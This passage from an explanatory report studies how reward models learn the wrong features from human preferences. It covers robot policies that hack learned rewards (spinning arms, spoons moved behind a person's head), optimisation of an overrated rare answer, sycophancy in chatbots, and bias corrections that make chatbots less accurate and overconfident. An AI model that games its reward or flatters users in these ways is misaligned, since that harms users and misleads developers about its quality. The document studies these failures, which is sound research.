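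The alternative is to show raters more. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheaper ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which raters check the accuracy of individual sentences, using online research and, in some conditions, information from an AI fact-checker. Extra information can help only if it includes what the rater lacks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which the original user preferred an answer that ended by asking about a film the user had watched. Three raters without AI assistance agreed, but three with assistance chose a version with a generic introduction and closing paragraph. The assisted raters couldn't see the earlier conversation, which may explain the user's choice, so their disagreement doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

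## How irrelevant and badly built features mislead a learned reward

Adding features lets a reward model express more preferences and can prevent misattribution, but each extra feature also gives the model another way to fit the same choices. The model can therefore learn a reward that predicts choices very well but still trains a robot to do the wrong thing, even if every choice is correct and no relevant feature is missing.

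### High test accuracy, poor behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem. It used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

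Each task has a known reward, which took the place of a human rater. The researchers trained an expert policy on this reward and then varied how often it acted at random, from never to always. This gave them 324 attempts of varying quality, and comparing every pair produced 52,326 error-free preferences. A neural network learned a reward from these preferences, and the researchers trained a new policy on the learned reward. They tested the learned reward's accuracy on 1,770 pairs of new attempts.

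| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success after training on it | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies above the good ones, so the training algorithm did not cause the failure. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 under that reward and −42.7 under the true reward. The policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4 under the learned reward and −5.6 under the true one.

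More comparisons didn't reliably help. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 6% to 60%, but success in Itch Scratching never exceeded 1.3%. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% and success from 4% to 10%, while the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

HalfCheetah, a running task, was an exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the features. With 7,140 comparisons or more, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one.

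### How a distractor gets weight

The reward model for Reacher received 13 numbers. Five matter: the three coordinates of the offset between the arm's tip and the target, and the torques at the two joints. The other eight, including how fast each joint turns, are distractors. The robot trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun.

In the training data, faster movement was associated with slightly higher true reward, and the network learned a small positive weight on speed. Even a small weight can do a lot of harm. Suppose it adds 0.05 to the reward per unit of speed. If speeds in the data never exceed 10, the error is at most 0.5 and rarely changes which attempt scores higher. But a robot that spins at a speed of 200 gains 10 points from the same error, which could easily outweigh the penalty for missing the target.

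A reward model that had unlimited data and used the relevant features perfectly would give a distractor no weight, as long as the distractor sometimes varied independently of those features. Real reward models have limited data and use the relevant features imperfectly. In a finite dataset, each distractor gets some weight by chance, and an optimiser can push each one in whichever direction raises the predicted reward. The false reward then grows roughly in proportion to the number of distractors.

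The network may also use the relevant features imprecisely. Reacher's true reward depends on the distance to the target, which the network has to compute from the three offsets. Any error in this calculation acts like an omitted feature, so the network gives weight to distractors that correlate with the error.

When Tien's group removed the distractor features from Reacher step by step, performance improved almost linearly. Removing all of them also raised test accuracy slightly, so the training data contained some evidence that these features were irrelevant. Removing distractors generally helped in Itch Scratching too, but not in Feeding, where the main error involved a feature that mattered.

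### Relevant features in the wrong form

The reward model for Feeding received the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. If d is the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimetres, positive in front and negative behind, a reward for closeness should be −|d|. But in nearly all the attempts in the data, the spoon approached from the front, where −|d| and −d are equal. When the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| is −20 and −d is +20. The learned reward behaved like −d, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

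The model had the information it needed, since d determines |d|. A neural network can learn to compute |d| from d, but it could fit data from one side of the head without doing so. Supplying |d| as a feature would fix this error, and including enough attempts that went behind the head might also fix it.

Itch Scratching required a more complicated calculation. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The model received the positions and forces needed to check these conditions, but it still failed after the researchers added data, enlarged the network and removed the distractors. Performance improved sharply once they added a feature, "scratched", which recorded whether the robot had completed the motion. Adding a feature can therefore help even if it contains no new information, because the network no longer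 has to learn a calculation it might get wrong.

The researchers also tested what happens when information really is missing. In one set of Feeding runs, a reward model with all the features produced a policy that succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 60% in the main experiment. When the model lacked information about the food, success fell to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. As in the omitted-variable formula, the model gave extra weight to other features, including a joint angle that had nothing to do with the true reward.

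The robot could feed the person without observing the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same restricted view. Only the reward model needed the information, so a designer can't choose the reward model's features just by asking what the robot needs to do the task.

### Why held-out accuracy misses the fault

As in the accuracy–length example, the test pairs shared the training data's patterns, so a reward that relied on fast arms or on spoons staying in front of the mouth still scored well. Optimisation then produced outcomes unlike any in the test. The audit distribution is the fixed set of outcomes on which developers evaluate a reward model, and the policy-induced distribution is the outcomes an agent produces after training on that reward model.

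Tien and colleagues used EPIC to compare each learned reward with the true one. EPIC measures how far apart two reward functions are on a given set of outcomes, and a distance of zero means they are equivalent. The table shows the distance for each learned reward.

| Learned reward | Distance on outcomes like the training data | Distance on outcomes after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
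| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Error-free preferences | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy preferences | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| All relevant features | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food information hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network and the one trained on noisy preferences look better than their counterparts on the first measure and worse on the second. Hiding the food information, by contrast, does damage that shows on ordinary outcomes too. A check on familiar data may therefore reveal a missing important feature more easily than a distractor. However, EPIC requires the true reward, which developers have only in simulations.

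The noisy preferences came from a simulated rater who chose according to the Bradley–Terry rule with β = 1. The rater mislabelled only about 3% of pairs, but these errors made the resulting policies much worse without lowering test accuracy. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

Later work has also found that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts how good the resulting policy will be. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to similarly good policies across 12 control tasks. For language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between reward models' accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 and the improvement they produced in training. Accuracy on prompts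 from the training set predicted that improvement better.

### How one bad answer can win

Accuracy is an average over many pairs, but an optimiser searches for the outcome with the highest score, so a single overrated outcome can be enough to lead to a bad choice. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt, where the reward is 0.6 times an answer's true acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score.

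| Answer | Frequency before training | True acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the average acceptability is 0.743. The reward looks good on these answers, with a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability. It correctly ranks two different answers drawn at these frequencies 92% of the time, because C hardly ever appears. But C has the highest reward, so a language model that maximizes the reward without restraint will always give C, and average acceptability will fall to 0.4.

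Moderate optimisation would have helped. RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. At λ = 0.05, average acceptability rises to 0.86, mainly because A replaces B. As the penalty weakens further, average acceptability falls to 0.78 at λ = 0.01 and 0.55 at λ = 0.005.

The example fits a definition of reward hacking that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earns. They prove that penalising departures from the base policy can guarantee an improvement, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty.

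For single answers, a short argument gives a guarantee of this kind. Measure changes in both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus an uncorrelated remainder, and the harm from the remainder depends on how far the new policy has moved:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared proportional change in the answers' probabilities. It grows quickly when a rare answer becomes common. In Gans's example with λ = 0.05, χ² is about 0.8, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.35 standard deviations (the actual gain is 0.73). If the model always gives C, χ² is 49, and the formula guarantees only that the loss is at most 2.25 standard deviations (the actual loss is 2.19).

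Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty covers the states a policy reaches as well as its actions. It prevented reward hacking in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in RLHF. Tien's group had tried a related penalty, which made performance worse. They estimated the distance from the training data with a classifier that they didn't update as the robot learned, and the robot apparently exploited the classifier's errors too. Even an effective penalty only limits how far the policy can exploit a bad weight, and doesn't correct the weight.

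### Colour, size and spilled nuts

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built a simulated test in which colour is the distractor. A robot should handle the larger of two cubes, and in the training data for each task the larger cube always has the same colour. A standard reward model for picking up cubes, given numerical data about the scene, correctly predicted 98% of choices with the original colours and 54% after the researchers swapped them. With camera images instead, the swap reduced accuracy from 83% to 17%. That is far below chance, which suggests that the model was mostly following colour.

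Their remedy gives the model a reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". The method splits the network's representation of an attempt into two parts, one that lines up with the representation of the reason and one that holds the remainder. It then trains the network so that the first part explains the choice and the second adds equally to both attempts' rewards. After training on two tasks with numerical data, the model was 82% accurate on the swapped picking task, and still 78% accurate when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. However, the reasons were computer-generated and always correct, which real explanations may not be.

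Other causal methods try to separate relevant from irrelevant factors without asking for reasons. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) does this for language models, where the irrelevant factors include length and style.

Reward models for real robots make similar mistakes. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three recent models that score robot videos against written instructions by comparing their scores with human judgements. The models ranked 72–77% of pairs correctly when the robot had to pick something up and put it down, but only 52–62% when it had to use a tool. In one video, a robot spilled some of the nuts it was pouring onto a plate, yet two of the models kept raising its reward as it poured.

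Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consist mostly of successful attempts, so progress is a good proxy for success in them. They gave one of the models, which uses GPT-5, examples of failures without retraining it. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step scores for the failed attempts improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same benchmark tasks as the evaluation, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

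Another explanation is that the models lack features such as force and touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these attempts accurately without such signals. This is a good reply for visible failures like spilled nuts, but a robot that squeezes a cup too hard may look the same on video as one that grips it properly.

### Broader data or fewer features

These results suggest that the problem may be narrow data, and that removing distractors may be the wrong fix. Training on a few attempts in which the arm spun fast and missed would have kept the model from rewarding speed. Removing features is also risky, since a designer who drops the wrong one may end up with a robot that spills the food. Nor could removal have fixed the signed distance, because the model needed that feature.

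Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly argue that developers should put more effort into collecting data in which the relevant factors vary in a controlled way, although they found that changes to a reward model's architecture also help. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) found that a reward model generalises well only if its training comparisons cover the kinds it will face. According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), preference data closer to the distribution the policy produces should, in theory, also reduce the mismatch.

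More data of the same kind helps much less. Hwang's group increased the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, and the standard methods barely improved when the colours were swapped. More varied data helped more. Training one model on four tasks, with a larger cube that was red in two and blue in the other two, raised accuracy on the swapped picking task with camera images from 17% to 53% without any reasons.

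Tien and colleagues tried to get the right variety by collecting comparisons of whatever the optimised policy does. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten attempts from the latest policy, added comparisons involving them to the data, and trained the reward and the policy further. The policy still behaved poorly, even though test accuracy stayed high. They describe this experiment as preliminary, so a larger effort might work. But even a reward that works for one agent may not be right in general. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues study learned rewards that fail when researchers reuse them to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent may try things that the first one never did.

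Broader data can't replace a missing feature or correct a badly measured one. In simulations, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) found that the error from slightly wrong features remained as the number of comparisons grew.

The designer of a small, hand-built feature list can easily remove clearly irrelevant features, which worked well in Reacher. The designer can also vary each feature independently, as conjoint researchers do. A language model may be able to do some of the filtering. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses one to screen out distractors in a simulation with four relevant and four irrelevant features, and its robot needed fewer corrective demonstrations than the alternatives.

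Both options are less practical for a network that learns its features from video or text, because nobody has a list of its distractors. A bigger network may not help either. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) finds that larger robot reward models score much like smaller ones, and attributes their weaknesses partly to a shortage of real failures in training. Broader data is the better remedy for distractors in these models, provided it includes cases where the misleading pattern fails. Developers can look for such cases in the failures robots already produce, which Tian and colleagues urge them to keep and share instead of filtering out.

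## What language-model reward models learn as features, and what happens when one is corrected

The reward models that train chatbots read the whole text of an answer, so few of its properties are missing from their input. The preferences they can express depend on which properties the network turns into usable features, and nobody chooses those directly. Developers often notice an unwanted feature, such as length, only after training, and then try to remove it from the reward. This can make a chatbot worse in ways that the usual tests don't detect.

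### From text to a score

A typical reward model, like the one in *Nemotron-Cascade*, is a pretrained language model with a linear layer on top. The language model turns the prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers that serves as φ(x), and the linear layer supplies the weights.

Pretraining shaped the embedding to help predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It records whatever helped with that, such as topic, tone and whether a passage sounds like an expert wrote it. Raters care about only some of these properties. Most properties correspond to a direction in the embedding, meaning a particular combination of many entries, rather than to a single entry.

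How much the preference data can change these features depends on which parts of the network developers train. If they freeze the network and fit only the linear layer, the model can reweight existing features but can't create new ones. Full fine-tuning can change everything. A common compromise is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, use to train reward models. It keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction to it:

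W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they have about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The correction can change the matrix's output along at most 32 directions. Small changes in many layers can still produce a new feature, but training has to build it from what the model learned in pretraining.

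The linear layer also limits which preferences the model can express. Suppose one entry of the embedding is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and another is 1 if the answer refuses and −1 if it complies. Raters want the chatbot to refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same request, so the harmfulness entry cancels, and the layer has to give refusing the same weight in every conversation. As with the dentist reminders, a feature equal to the product of the two entries would solve this. The linear layer can't multiply entries, but the network's earlier layers can compute the product and include it in the embedding.

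A linear layer also has difficulty separating properties that have nearly the same direction. Suppose accuracy shifts the embedding by one unit in some direction, and a confident tone shifts it by one unit in a direction only 10 degrees away. To give accuracy one point and confidence none, the layer needs a weight vector of length 5.8, compared with 1 if the directions were perpendicular. A vector that long magnifies noise, and fitting procedures tend to produce shorter ones. A vector of length 1 along the accuracy direction would give a confident tone 0.98 points, almost as much as accuracy.

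Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models as reward models on the HH-RLHF data to test whether supplying some features explicitly would help. With text alone, every model scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of chosen from rejected answers. They then added the answer's length, whether it was a refusal, its toxicity and its similarity in meaning to the prompt, and let these features interact with the embedding. All ten models improved, and the best reached 0.84.

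The text already determines all four features, so the gain came mostly from making information easier to use, much as the "scratched" feature did for the robot. The gain doesn't show that the new reward is better for training a chatbot. If raters choose longer answers for the wrong reasons, a model with a length feature will predict their choices better and reward padding more.

### Values carried over from pretraining

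Because the features come from pretraining, two reward models can learn different values from the same comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking for the greatest thing ever in one word and recording the score a reward model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In earlier work, Christian and others had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

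The 2026 study covered ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. It used a list from psychology that sorts words into agency (such as success and skills) and communion (such as love and friends). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. Among the ten top-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

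The underlying Gemma and Llama models already show the same difference in the probabilities they give these words. To see whether preference data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In tests with different amounts of data, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000.

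Two reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a large gap. Their training deliberately preserved the network's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

One explanation is that comparisons of ordinary answers contain little information about whether love is better than freedom, so many reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, and training settles on one close to where it started. The results show that the choice of base model partly determines the reward, but not how much ordinary chatbot conversations would differ, because single words are unusual answers. The penalty for drifting doesn't correct the base model's influence, because it only keeps the chatbot close to its own starting model.

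### Written reasoning and rubrics

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write an assessment of the answer and then give a score or pick a winner, instead of using a linear layer to produce the score. They can work in steps, for example by classifying a request as harmful or harmless before assessing a refusal. Developers can read the assessment, although it may not reflect what actually determined the score. These models still depend on their pretrained features to represent the answer.

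A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "gives the correct dose" or "advises seeing a doctor". A judge, often another language model, marks a response on each criterion, and a formula combines the marks, usually as a weighted sum. The criteria are again an explicit list of features, φ₁ to φₖ, written in plain English. Developers can read and edit them, and write different criteria for different prompts.

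A rubric also has the limits of any other feature list. Two answers that meet the same criteria get the same score, even if one is much kinder. If criteria interact, the rubric needs an extra criterion for the combination. The judge applying the rubric also relies on features of its own, so it may mark an answer as accurate because it sounds authoritative.

Even experts can disagree about what a rubric's criteria mean. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues in which three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate the same responses about mental health. Their intraclass correlation was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Using interviews, the researchers traced the psychiatrists' consistent differences to incompatible clinical frameworks, so clearer instructions might not have helped much.

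### Length, style and agreement

Current reward models still respond to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an average absolute correlation of 0.32 between reward and answer length for five of them on AlpacaEval, a set of general chatbot requests. Some developers now balance their preference data to weaken this link, but this correction can go too far. According to the paper, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that several leading reward models had come to favour shorter answers, which made them worse at preferring long correct maths solutions over short wrong ones.

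The annotators in Bharadwaj's study usually chose answers with lists, but preferences about style can differ between datasets. In a 2025 study, Findeis and colleagues tested the rule "prefer neutrality over information" on the comparisons where it applied. It matched 58.0% of human choices in PRISM but only 40.8% in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. A reward model trained on one of these datasets could therefore learn the opposite preference from one trained on the other.

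Raters are also more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views, according to work by Sharma and colleagues reviewed in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). Chatbots trained on such choices can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear.

Whether training increases sycophancy depends on the answers the chatbot gives at the start. Shapira and colleagues, whose analysis the same review describes, found that the direction of change follows the covariance between agreement and reward among those answers. For small changes, a similar rule applies to any feature:

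change in a feature's average ≈ covariance of the feature with the reward / λ

λ is again the strength of the penalty for drifting. Training can therefore increase a feature that has no weight in the reward if it tends to occur with features that do.

A response's length is linked to whether it agrees with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every post used, other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. Endorsing someone takes fewer words than explaining what they did wrong, so a reward that favours short answers might also favour flattering ones.

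### Subtracting a feature from the reward

Many methods for removing a bias estimate how much a reward model relies on a feature and subtract that amount. *Reward Bias Substitution* defines linear reliance as a regression coefficient. The developer takes the answers in the audit distribution, regresses their rewards on a list of measured features, and reads off the coefficient g for each feature. To correct for length, the developer computes

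corrected reward = reward − g_length × length

If g_length is 0.7 per hundred words, a 300-word answer loses 2.1 points. A new regression on the same answers, using the corrected scores, will give length a coefficient of exactly zero and leave the other coefficients unchanged.

The coefficient g_length measures the contribution of length beyond the other features on the list. This follows from a theorem by Ragnar Frisch, Frederick Waugh and Michael Lovell. Suppose the developer removes from both length and reward everything that the other features predict, then regresses what is left of the reward on what is left of length. The coefficient will be the same as in the full regression. If the list omits confidence, g_length will include part of its effect, as in the omitted-variable formula.

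The corrected reward can still correlate with length even when its coefficient on length is zero. If confident answers tend to be shorter and the reward still gives higher scores to confident answers, it will tend to give higher scores to short ones too.

The subtraction can also change the spread of the rewards. In one of the paper's examples, length had partly offset the other features, and removing it raises the standard deviation of the reward from 1.12 to 1.41. In training, this has the same effect as weakening the penalty for drifting by about a fifth, in addition to the intended correction. This change in scale doesn't affect accuracy on pairs of answers, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking.

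### Four outcomes with the same test scores

One can judge a correction by comparing a chatbot trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* calls the correction a success if the true reward rises and no other unwanted feature changes on average. If the true reward rises but another unwanted feature also changes, the success is "contaminated". If another unwanted feature changes and the true reward doesn't rise, the result is substitution. If the true reward falls and no other unwanted feature changes, the result is overcorrection.

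The paper proves that no score on the audit distribution can distinguish these four outcomes. Its proof uses three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model is the sum of all three. In the audit distribution, the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The regression gives length a coefficient of 1, so the corrected reward is confidence plus quality.

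Suppose developers use these two rewards to train chatbots from four starting models. In each starting model's answers, the features have the same means and variances as before, but length is correlated with the other two. The covariance rule above is exact because the reward is linear and the features are normal. The table shows how far training moves the features' averages when λ is 1.

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Rise in confidence, original → corrected reward | Rise in quality, original → corrected reward |
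|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| Substitution | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.2 → 1.0 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

In the substitution row, for example, rewarding length raised quality a little but lowered confidence, because longer answers were less confident. Removing length from the reward therefore raises confidence and slightly lowers quality.

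The audit answers, the original reward, the corrected reward and the true reward are the same in all four rows, so any score computed from them is also the same, even if it uses the true reward. Adding more test pairs or measuring more features on the audit answers wouldn't make the scores differ between rows.

The paper's proof uses a correlation of +0.5 where the table has −0.5, so confidence falls in the proof. This still meets the paper's definition of substitution, which includes any change in another unwanted feature. That is a weakness of the definition, since a fall in unwarranted confidence would be welcome. Reversing the sign doesn't affect the argument.

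The theorem holds because a test that doesn't account for the starting model can't predict effects that depend on that model. Such tests can still be useful on average. In a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, which the paper cites, the rank correlation between reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and how well they worked was 0.75 for picking the best of several answers and 0.61 for training with a standard algorithm. A developer may find that good enough for choosing between reward models, but a RewardBench score can't show that a particular correction worked.

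The proof also requires the audit answers to differ from the starting model's answers. If developers audit the starting model's own answers and know λ, they can weight each answer by e^(reward/λ) to estimate the averages after training. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives, like answer C in Gans's example.

### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

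The same paper tested a length correction by training a small Llama chatbot, with three billion parameters, using rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading open reward model. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every hundred tokens in an answer, and repeated the training four times at each setting. They then tested the chatbots on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and on trivia questions, for which a chatbot had to give an answer and the probability that the answer was right.

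| | Before training | No length penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers, as intended. But at the higher penalty, the chatbot also got far fewer trivia questions right and was slightly more confident in its answers, and its confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems. Training without a penalty produced none of them, so the penalty was the cause.

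The researchers interpret this as substitution, in which training with the length penalty increased confidence instead of length. That is plausible, because hedging adds words and earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. However, stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so the chatbot became overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. Without the small rise in confidence, this would count as an overcorrection under the paper's definitions.

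The size of the damage is also uncertain. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the higher penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and the drop at the lower penalty is within the margin of error. Sycophancy showed no clear trend, despite the link between short and flattering answers in the Reddit data. It was measured by how often the chatbot abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it.

### Thirty published corrections

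Published methods can fail in similar ways. The researchers retested one by Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. When they pooled answers to all prompts on AlpacaEval, the method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04.

Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models ended up favouring shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger correlation with length than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five models ended up favouring longer answers. The pooled figure is misleading because it mixes differences between prompts, some of which need long answers, with differences between answers to the same prompt, and only the latter matter when choosing the best answer to a prompt. In two of the tests, the chosen answers became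 worse by more than the margin of error.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting, counting two failures the researchers found themselves. Another 12 report that the resulting chatbot improved, but not what happened to a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on the chatbot's true reward. None of the 30 measured the chatbot's confidence after the correction.

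Of the 30 methods, twelve reported improvements. Some of these may well be clean successes, but their published results are equally consistent with contaminated ones.

### A check that can tell them apart

The paper also proves that a more direct check is enough to identify the outcome. The developer trains one chatbot on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then measures the change in true reward and in the average of every other unwanted feature. The proof is short because the paper defines the outcomes by these same changes. Since the check uses only the two chatbots, it also works for methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

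To reduce the computation this requires, the paper suggests either a short training run or having an existing chatbot write several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. It recommends using at least two starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. If the true reward falls, the developer can try subtracting only a fraction of the estimated coefficient. If some fraction helps, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried information that people valued.

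The theorem's assumptions are mostly mild. Rewards and features must stay within bounds on the starting model's answers, and no feature may duplicate the others. It must also be possible to change each feature while holding the rest fixed, which is not always true in text. For instance, a 20-character answer can't contain 50 exclamation marks.

Two other requirements are much harder to meet. The developer has to measure the true reward, which the reward model is supposed to stand in for. Accuracy is a reasonable substitute on trivia questions, but for advice about a divorce, the best available measure may be another judge's rating of the response. The paper advises against a judge that uses the same criteria as the reward model, since it will tend to share the reward model's mistakes.

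The list of unwanted features must also be complete. If a correction makes a chatbot more condescending and nobody measures condescension, the correction will still pass the check. In the paper's words, a developer can therefore claim only "no substitution within the measured panel". The check also compares averages, so it would miss a correction that made half the answers more confident and the other half less so.

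### Can a model separate real factors from spurious ones?

A more ambitious approach is to learn features that contain no spurious information from the start. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that hidden factors determine each text and that only some of them reflect what people want. They prove that a model can recover those factors under certain conditions. A reward trained only on the factors that reflect what people want would then ignore the spurious ones.

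Their first theorem covers cases where the developer can measure the source of the bias, such as length. It treats every factor that varies with length as spurious and every factor independent of length as real. The text must determine the factors uniquely, and a change in length must change the probability of any event that depends on the spurious factors. The model can then recover the real factors in a transformed form that keeps all their information. Length needs to take only two values, and the factors can influence one another.

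But many things people value do vary with length. In the earlier example, accuracy rises with length, so the method can keep at most the part of accuracy that length doesn't predict. The resulting reward would be twice accuracy minus 1.2 points per hundred words. Raters subtract only 0.5, so the method would overcorrect and create a bias against long answers. An answer with 300 extra words and the usual gain in accuracy would get no credit, although raters would value it at 2.1 points.

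The guarantee also doesn't prevent substitution. In the four-outcome example, length and confidence are independent in the audit distribution, so a method that worked perfectly on those data would classify confidence as a real factor. It would learn the same corrected reward as before, confidence plus quality, which could lead to any of the four outcomes. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, because recovering factors from one set of answers doesn't determine how those factors are correlated in another.

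A second theorem by Ng and colleagues uses differences between raters, so the developer doesn't need to know the source of the bias. Suppose one rater's judgements depend on factors 1 to 4 and another's on factors 3 to 5. The model can recover factors 3 and 4, which they share. The shared factors are the real ones only if every rater cares about all the real factors and no spurious factor influences every rater. The theorem also assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of the factors, and that the weights vary enough between raters.

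Preference data often fail to meet even the practical requirements. The theorem works with a separate reward for each rater, but most datasets record only choices, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that rater IDs aren't reliably available. They also hypothesize, but haven't tested, that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgements in the same direction. If they are right, these conditions could be a spurious influence that all the raters share.

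Recruiting more raters would make one of the theorem's conditions easier to meet and the other harder. In a large group, someone is probably indifferent to length, which would be enough to show that length is spurious. But someone probably also never checks facts, and the model would then discard accuracy for the same reason.

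## How to test whether a feature set is adequate

When a reward model is missing a feature, its weights still look normal, and it may predict new choices very well, as the faulty rewards for the feeding and scratching robots did. Developers therefore need to test the features themselves. Several tests exist, but each overlooks some missing features, and some also flag adequate feature sets as inadequate.

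### Matched pairs

A reward model has to predict an even split between aliased outcomes, so an uneven split is evidence that the features leave something out.

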